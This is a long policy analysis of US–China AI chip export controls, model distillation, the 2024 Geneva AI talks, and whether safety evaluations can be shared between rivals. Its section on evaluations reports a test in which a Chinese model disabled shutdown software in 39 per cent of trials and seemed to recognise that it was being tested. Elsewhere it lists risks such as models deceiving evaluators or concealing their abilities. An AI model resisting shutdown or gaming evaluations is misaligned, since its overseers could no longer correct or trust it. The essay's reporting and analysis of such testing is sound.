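On 17 November China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and called for a return to consultation. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports a spokesperson's complaint of interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The Foreign Ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint has some merit, because the rule can require a Malaysian company to ask Washington before renting machines in Malaysia to a Chinese customer. Both ministries also accused the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* expected the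 dispute to affect the talks on AI safety.

China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony lapse. These minerals go into chips and military equipment. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) connected the suspension's approaching deadline with the dispute. Instead, the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension on 24 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, explained in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China still had many options and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

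China had used these minerals in the chip dispute before, banning their export to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the American rules on chipmaking. Its strongest leverage, however, is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers turn some of them into the small, powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of magnet rare earths and makes an even larger share of the magnets.

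In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some Western car factories soon had to stop production for lack of magnets. In October it announced far wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. These controls closely resembled American chip controls, which also apply to products abroad. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended its October rules for a year and the United States suspended the rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries. That exchange is the clearest evidence that a country can use restrictions on mineral exports to win relief from technology controls.

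Each use of this leverage weakens it, because buyers look for other suppliers. On the day Beijing protested against the chip rule, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep its advantage for some time. Its restraint in November may also have had domestic reasons, since Xi wants a stable relationship with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

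### Few orders for the H200

According to Reuters, Bessent attributed the small number of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, which he judged "probably many years behind". He had an interest in presenting the controls as both generous and effective, but Chinese policy is consistent with his explanation. In 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told some of the largest to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. When a company buys Huawei's chips, Huawei gains money and experience, and software engineers have more reason to write for its systems. China would lose some of these benefits if its companies went back to Nvidia.

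Chinese buyers had other reasons to hesitate. Washington had allowed H20 sales, banned them and allowed them again within a few months, so a buyer could not count on future supplies or repairs. The licence conditions would also give American officials information about who was using the chips. And Blackwell chips are better than anything a Chinese company could buy at home, and until November 2026 it could legally rent them in Malaysia. Now that this option is closing, orders for the H200 may rise.

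### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer with too few chips can save some of the work through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House accused Chinese organisations of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Chinese government called the charge baseless and said it protects intellectual property.

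Anthropic could see the traffic on its own servers, so its count of exchanges deserves some weight. Its attribution of the accounts to particular companies is harder for outsiders to check. The figures also do not measure how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic traced most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies and also publishes technical papers describing its own methods.

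Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes chip controls less effective because the American developer has already used the compute needed to produce those answers. It also affects the safety talks, because a laboratory that expects a rival to copy its models will hesitate to give that rival's engineers more information about them, even for testing.

Many Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to this approach in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. Alibaba, Moonshot and others also release open-weight models, and the Chinese government promotes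 open-source AI at home and abroad.

The strategy suits a country short of chips because users who download a model run it on their own machines. The developer can therefore win customers around the world without having the data centres to serve them. Low prices and free downloads also make it harder for American companies to charge high ones. But the developers give up revenue, and they cannot withdraw a published model if someone finds a dangerous flaw in it.

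Export controls do little to limit the competition over models. The November rule removed Biden's control on model parameters, though that control had covered only closed models, not published ones.

### How far apart the models are

Estimates of the American lead differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It combined the results of many tests into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to reach each American score. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in fields such as programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate describes one model rather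 than the whole Chinese industry.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, on a ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. Many everyday questions do not require a frontier model, so such a ranking can show two models as nearly equal even when one is much better at difficult research or hacking.

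All three comparisons rely on models that the testers could use, so they may understate the American lead when a company withholds its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They may also overstate the lead's practical effect, since a lead in mathematics matters little to a business that wants a cheap translation tool. Trump's estimate of a year or more is higher than the two test-based figures but within the range that Epoch found. For the safety talks, the gap in dangerous abilities matters most. If that gap were seven or eight months, American laboratories would have only that long to find defences before Chinese developers, some of whom publish their models, reached the same level.

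### Do the controls slow China down?

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies have also worked hard to get round the controls. The Institute for Progress expected rented chips abroad to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. These figures are rough because the think tank has to estimate secret trade, and it also favours strict controls. But companies probably would not rent chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones if Huawei could sell them enough good chips.

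Huawei has difficulty producing AI chips in large numbers. The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 that year. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it has struggled to produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Controls on these machines may slow China for longer than controls on chips, because a new generation of machines takes many years to develop.

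Opponents reply that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and he called the policy a failure. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, which gives him a reason to oppose them, but the small number of H200 orders supports his view that customers can be hard to win back. The chip shortage also gave Chinese developers a reason to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 with far fewer chips than the largest American laboratories had, and published methods that others could copy.

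V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it appears, because it was trained on H800s, powerful American chips that Nvidia had sold legally before October 2023. The growth of China's chip industry is also hard to credit to American policy alone. Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls, and would probably have kept supporting the industry without them. But the controls gave private companies such as Alibaba a reason to buy Chinese chips, which government encouragement alone had not done.

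The controls reduce the compute China has now, but they also create demand that helps Chinese chipmakers improve. The evidence for the first effect is currently stronger, since Chinese companies want more home-grown chips than they can get. An American official who expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years will accept the risk of a stronger Huawei in the 2030s, while one who expects a longer contest has more reason to worry about it.

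The February 2027 deadline offers a partial test. If data centres in Malaysia drop their Chinese customers and orders for the H200 then rise sharply, Chinese chips were not ready to replace the ones in Malaysia. If orders stay low while Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models, opponents of the controls will have a stronger case. Smuggling could spoil the comparison, because the chips that Chinese customers give up in Malaysia may end up in China.

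## Trading chips for safety, or keeping the two apart

American officials decide case by case whether Chinese companies may buy advanced chips, so they could offer to approve more sales if Beijing promised safer AI. Making a safety agreement depend on chip concessions in this way is called linkage. Linkage can also be a threat, as when a government cancels climate talks to punish a rival over Taiwan. The opposite is separation, in which governments deal with each issue separately and do not let a dispute over one hold up the other.

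A delegate who refuses to discuss testing until the Americans discuss licences is practising linkage, but merely complaining about chips at a safety meeting doesn't count. Licence conditions are harder to classify because they fall in between. Washington already requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. If it also required them to test every model trained on those chips for dangerous abilities, it would be trading chips for safety one company at a time, without any agreement between the governments.

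### The Geneva talks of May 2024

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in April 2024 to hold the first official talks on AI (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). On 14 May, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel (The Japan Times, 2024).

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), it also included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation also included officials from the science ministry and the state economic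 planner.

American officials had told reporters before the talks that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and explain how each country was dealing with them. They did not want a joint statement and ruled out joint research, and one of them added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. Washington had therefore already decided to keep chip controls out of the safety talks.

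The Chinese delegates tried to get the limits on technology exports reversed and proposed joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), although the Americans had excluded both subjects in advance. Keaten and Chan (2024) compared the two governments' summaries in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Washington had raised its own complaint about Chinese misuse of AI, without giving details, and Beijing had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions.

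Center blames Chinese priorities. In an interview published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Chinese delegates were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan believed the delegates found the extreme risks abstract, and he told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts that the delegates were as ignorant of those risks as they claimed.

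The disagreement between Sullivan and Remler matters for linkage. If the Chinese delegates really thought loss of control was far-fetched, the Americans had offered them nothing they cared to discuss. If they were pretending, they may have been withholding cooperation on safety to get more in return for it.

Other Biden officials gave the journalist Sebastian Mallaby a cultural explanation, which he relayed to The Wire China. They said China has no memory of anything like the Cuban missile crisis and associates catastrophe with political disasters such as the Great Leap Forward. But when Mallaby visited China recently, people at Chinese companies and research institutes brought up AI safety without being asked.

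Outside experts often blame a mismatch between the delegations. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The participant lists only partly support this account. China's delegation included several technical ministries, and on the American side, Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy, as an article in Project Syndicate points out. The delegates' instructions were probably a bigger obstacle than any mismatch in expertise.

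No Chinese participant seems to have given an interview like Center's, and Beijing did not call the meeting a failure in the summary that Geopolitechs translated. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, explained why the delegates had brought up American restrictions. In his view, the United States uses AI as a weapon to suppress China's development, so its restrictions belong in any discussion of how to govern the technology.

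Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". China does not appear to have received any chips in return, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls about two weeks later. The agreement therefore suggests that the two countries can reach a safety understanding without a trade, at least when it requires little of either side.

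### The case for "chips for safety"

Singer describes "chips for safety" as a deal in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He notes that the United States rejected the idea in 2024. The case for it depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

For such a trade to work, China must want the chips enough to make concessions on safety to get them. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council thinks export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so Washington might have to offer Blackwell chips or easier access to rented ones.

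The safety commitments must also be worth more to Washington than the advantage it gives up. Mallaby thinks the controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). If he is right, Washington would give up little by lifting them. But Chinese developers are still short of compute, which suggests that the controls do hold them back. The commitments are more likely to outweigh the lost advantage for second-tier chips that Washington is willing to sell anyway. Around the May summit, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw American policy moving from blanket restriction towards conditional approval. Trump's condition for the H200 was a quarter of the proceeds, and he could have asked for safety testing as well.

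A third premise is that China would not take the same measures without getting something in return. This is doubtful, because its safety research is growing without American concessions. Singer cites Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. Chinese companies do less. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Washington could at least ask the other five for results.

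Finally, each side must be able to tell whether the other has delivered. Counting chips is much easier than judging a promise to develop AI responsibly. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, points to the 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking to help their companies. It did not last, partly because neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A promise to publish test results before releasing a model would be easier to check.

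The trade truce is an encouraging precedent. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and the chip rule of November 2026 strained the bargain further. But each side could see roughly what it was getting and could hold back if the other did. Safety measures are harder to adjust this way, because a government that weakens its safeguards in retaliation also endangers itself.

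### Objections in Washington

Beijing can abandon a safety promise at any time and keep using the chips it received in return. Suppose Washington approves 100,000 H200s in exchange for a pledge to test every Chinese frontier model before release. If all the chips arrive in the first month and the testing stops in the fourth, the United States cannot get them back. If 10,000 arrive each month, it can withhold the remaining 60,000. Renting out access to chips in a data centre gives the seller even more control, because the data centre can cut off a customer within hours.

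The objection is therefore strongest against large, one-off sales. China would also run a risk, since its laboratories could not take back what they had disclosed about their models if Washington refused the next licence, much as it cut off H20 sales in April 2025.

Another objection is that a trade would turn safety from a shared interest into a concession China makes in return for chips. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". If Washington offers chips in return for testing, Beijing has a reason to test less until they arrive and to treat the danger as an American worry. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions. The incentive to delay cooperation would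 be most dangerous in an emergency, if Chinese officials held back a warning about a runaway AI agent because a chip licence was pending.

Payment does not always have this effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, richer countries have paid developing ones, including China, to phase out harmful chemicals. All of them benefited from the result and still treated it as a common goal. But that money did not help China overtake the donors in a field they considered vital to their security, as advanced chips might.

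American politics may rule out a trade. Members of Congress want tougher limits on chip sales, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. The Commerce Department was already under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Semafor found in May that there were sceptics in both parties of even talking to China about AI. Trump approved sales of the H200 anyway. A president can therefore still sell chips if he wants to, but he will find it easier to defend selling them in return for a payment to the Treasury than for a Chinese promise.

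### The Chinese objection

Many in China distrust the safety talks. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "placing one country's security over that of others".

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, describes this concern in more detail in an essay that AI Safety in China summarises. She supports exchanges on testing and incident reporting, as long as both sides take part on equal terms. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessments and compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and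 cloud services. Six months later, the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of cloud services on national security grounds.

American policy has given Chinese officials other reasons for suspicion. *Striking a Balance* (The Diplomat, 2024), published after the Geneva meeting, noted that Washington justified its chip controls partly by citing concern about Chinese misuse of AI. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was planning "guardrails" around American models to keep them from China. "Guardrails" usually refers to safety measures, but here it meant an export restriction. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that such moves showed American hardliners would not change their attitude. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2024) expected the restrictions to grow much wider by the end of 2024, and the Commerce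 Department did extend them in December.

The handling of Mythos probably deepened the distrust. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic shared the model with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could repair their systems, but with none in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Washington had good reason not to want a rival to have a powerful hacking tool, but leaving Chinese banks without the same help makes the appeal to a shared interest less convincing in Beijing.

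Some American proposals also give Chinese critics grounds for their suspicions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest ones on American AI. He also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the safety agreements are meant to preserve that lead too.

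The accusation of containment is also useful to Beijing, because it helps Chinese developers avoid outside scrutiny and gives diplomats a reason to ask for concessions. It does not prove that China thinks the dangers are unreal. Center himself thinks that more Chinese researchers now take them seriously and that the leadership discusses them more openly than in 2024.

The Chinese objection is also an argument against keeping safety talks separate from chip controls. If Washington discusses safety while tightening the controls, the main reason for Chinese suspicion remains. Easing some controls would be better evidence of good faith than an assurance, because Washington would have to give something up. But Cai does not ask for chips in return for cooperation. Equal terms and a narrow agenda might reassure experts like her while requiring Washington to give up less.

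### Can the two stay apart?

Carnegie's Singer would reject any trade of chips for safety and confine the talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the safety dialogue should not be a negotiation. They adopt an idea from Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, who wants the two countries to work on safety "in parallel", with each sharing methods and taking precautions for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 nuclear statement as an example, since neither president made his policy depend on the other's. They also argue that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models or to press China to give up open-weight models.

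Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels where the governments already discuss them. But in 2026 the AI dialogue shares those channels. In early November Bessent raised the slow magnet shipments in a video call with He Lifeng, who is also his counterpart in the AI talks. The two men can put chips and safety on different agendas, or hand safety to technical experts who have no authority over trade. Even so, when they discuss safety, each will remember what the other did on trade. After the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, judged that the AI dialogue could not be fully separated from the wider relationship.

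The events of August 2022 support that judgement. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended military meetings as well as talks on law enforcement and climate change, which had nothing to do with the island. Kimmel recalls similar breaks after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. Some of the contacts cut off in 2022 resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke the next month, and talks on fentanyl were under way by the time of the Geneva meeting, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

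China reacted differently in November 2026, when Xi received Trump three days after Washington published the chip rule, despite the protests from Chinese ministries. According to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

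This one case disproves the claim that any new chip restriction will end contact on AI safety. It is much weaker evidence on whether the two issues will stay separate. Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and had a trade truce to protect, so he would have lost far more than an AI dialogue by turning Trump away. The rule was also a milder provocation than Pelosi's visit, since Washington could present it as closing a loophole, while China regards Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. Beijing may have put off its response, or held back in the hope of generous licensing, which would itself be a tacit form of linkage.

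We also can't know what the presidents would have agreed to without the rule. The rule may have made Chinese officials less willing to discuss testing in the detail Bessent had hoped for, but an hour was hardly enough time for that anyway.

A meeting between presidents is also a weak test, because the crisis of 2022 didn't prevent one either. Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, three months after China had suspended the lower-level talks. Technical work on AI safety would have to happen at that lower level.

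## Sharing safety assessments without helping the rival

Technical work between the two countries may well begin with testing, which Bessent raised in his speech of 10 November. In a safety assessment, testers check a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a bank's network, and dangerous behaviour, such as disabling software meant to shut it down. They then judge whether safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who may use the model make it safe enough to release.

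Some tests are hard to classify. A mathematics exam is not a safety assessment, although a model that scores well might be able to help a weapons designer. An army could use the results of a hacking test, which is a safety assessment, to judge how useful the model would be in an attack. China's official tests check whether a chatbot gives politically forbidden answers. Beijing considers this a safety issue, while American testers treat a refusal to discuss Chinese politics as censorship.

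### Five things the two sides could share

One side could share five things from an assessment with the other: the list of risks, the test methods, the test questions, the results, and access to the model. Each usually reveals more than the one before.

The United States and China both have an interest in the results of tests that measure whether an AI model helps a novice make a pathogen. As McGuire argues in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, the consequences could be catastrophic for both if a non-state actor used AI to develop a biological weapon.

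Suppose an American laboratory recruits 80 people with no training in biology and sets them a harmless exercise that needs similar skills. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Eight of the 40 people without the model succeed, compared with 14 of the 40 with it. The success rate rises from 20 to 35 per cent, and testers call this difference of 15 percentage points the uplift.

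If the laboratory shares only its **list of risks**, Chinese readers learn that it worries about novices working with pathogens. They can do little harm with that, because public documents already describe the danger. The list also gives testers on both sides a common agenda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shows that rival governments can contribute to such lists. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel.

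Even a list of risks can cause disputes, though. China's latest safety framework counts supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An American official who endorsed that list would accept that Washington's chip controls are a safety hazard.

The other side learns from the **test methods** how to choose the exercise, divide the participants and grade their work. Comparable methods matter because raw numbers can be misleading. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point uplift is about 19 points either way, so the model may not have helped at all. If two governments agreed on group sizes and grading, they could at least tell whether their laboratories had found the same thing.

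Methods also include elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a rival could use these techniques to improve its own models. It gives the example of telling language models to "think step by step", which made them much better at many tasks and was later built into some reasoning models. In the pathogen test, the laboratory could explain how it divided and graded its volunteers but keep its elicitation techniques secret.

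The **test questions** are more sensitive. A good set of questions about pathogens shows which steps experts consider hardest, which would interest anyone planning to make one. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise measure of a dangerous ability can guide a developer who wants to build it into a model. Questions also lose their value once they leak, because a model trained on them will score well whatever its real ability. If the two sides shared the questions and kept them secret from everyone else, they could give all their models the same test. They could instead share only harmless questions, to compare their grading, and keep the dangerous ones private. Early experiments suggest that a model can also be tested in a secure environment that keeps the questions private.

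The other side learns from the results how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work. Detailed results could help an attacker, since they may show which requests got past the safeguards. But they also give warning, because while American models are ahead, Chinese testers can learn from an American finding about pathogens what to look for in their own next models. Results usually reveal more than the test questions, but for pathogens, a one-line summary of the uplift (how much the model would help an attacker) reveals much less than the questions. The laboratory could therefore share the summary and withhold the questions.

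**Access to the model** reveals the most. Testers can ask it their own questions and check the developer's claims, which is the main benefit to both sides. They can also look for weaknesses to exploit, or collect its answers to train a competing model. To measure how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers may need a version without safeguards, which an American laboratory would be very unlikely to give to a Chinese one.

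Some safety tests need only the access that ordinary customers have. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, used that level of access to run 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after being warned of an imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

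Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, points out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models allow closer inspection. American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and examine them without asking, while Chinese testers cannot examine a closed American model such as Mythos unless Anthropic lets them. A promise of mutual access would therefore require the American side to give up more.

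### Which areas suit rivals

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways cooperation could backfire in each of four areas of technical safety work. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI systems or the computers they run on. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

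| Area | Speeding up AI in general | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Small, if both sides already know the facts under review | Inspectors might see a data centre's security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Small | Small | Small, unless the subject is sensitive or the text very detailed | No direct route, but a country may tilt a standard in its own favour |
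| Infrastructure | Possible with general-purpose tools | Less likely, because all partners can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or hidden flaws |
| Evaluations | Indirect, if developers chase high scores | Possible through elicitation techniques | High for hacking, low for biased answers | Possible if joint tests require special access |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols carry little risk because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

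Protocols that record common knowledge also have limited value, because people learn little from them. Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas by how safe cooperation would be and did not try to measure its benefits. Their ranking rests on their own reasoning rather than a record of past projects, and none of the 22 researchers listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have worried more about inspections of data centres.

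The four areas are also broad. Evaluations include tests for both biased answers and hacking ability, though Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing the tests for bias. Rivals can also cooperate on testing without running tests together, for example by agreeing on a standard for how to run a pathogen test. That standard would count as a protocol, while a joint trial of an unreleased model would count as an evaluation.

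In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined where the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by risk or form of regulation. Two of the researchers then rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak and settled disagreements by discussion.

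Among risks, the paper found strong overlap between the two countries only on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how AI works. Among forms of regulation, it found strong overlap on bringing companies, experts and officials together and on using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, disclosure and liability. The two countries thus agreed most on the quality of ordinary products and less on the dangers that later led Bessent and He Lifeng to hold talks.

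Documents from both countries favoured testing models before and after release, but the tests would look for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI addressed whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than existing sources do. In the pathogen example, a tester following the Chinese approach would check whether the model refuses the question, while one following the American approach would compare the two groups of novices. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it helped with a series of innocent-looking requests.

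The comparison is already partly out of date because many of the American passages came from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The sample also included model papers from only three American laboratories, compared with 13 Chinese corporate documents. Official documents do not show what companies do in practice. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers would sort the passages, and they warned that talks on a subject where the two sides agree are not necessarily the most valuable.

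### What China requires

China's binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. A developer could therefore create a dangerous system and run it internally for months without an assessment under these rules.

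A 2024 Chinese technical standard for assessing generative AI services calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI, according to research cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026*. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that one version of an official safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons but a later draft dropped them.

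The same standards committee, TC260, released a broader document on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the regulator's guidance, as an update to versions from 2024 and 2025. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers AI agents.

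The framework is not binding, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). It lists risks such as models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but the research firm SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability. Agents may become subject to mandatory duties, because China has begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for them (Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*).

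Chinese developers publish few safety test results. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers published them in a year, but SemiAnalysis found a much lower share when it counted individual releases. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch.

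The two counts are compatible. Concordia credits a company for publishing results even once, while SemiAnalysis counts every release and goes back to years when few developers anywhere tested for extreme dangers. Neither count shows how much testing companies do in private. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal tests. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, removed its public list of software flaws that its model had found, and now says it will publish findings through state databases. An American laboratory that shared a flaw with Z.ai would have to expect the Chinese government to learn of it.

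Outside testing in China is largely voluntary. *ChinAI #351* describes how CAICT invites companies to register their models for assessment, then issues certificates and publishes results. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem designed to test frontier models itself. It might therefore be a natural host for talks, but the Americans would still need to meet people from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab to discuss how the tests work.

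### What American laboratories and the government do

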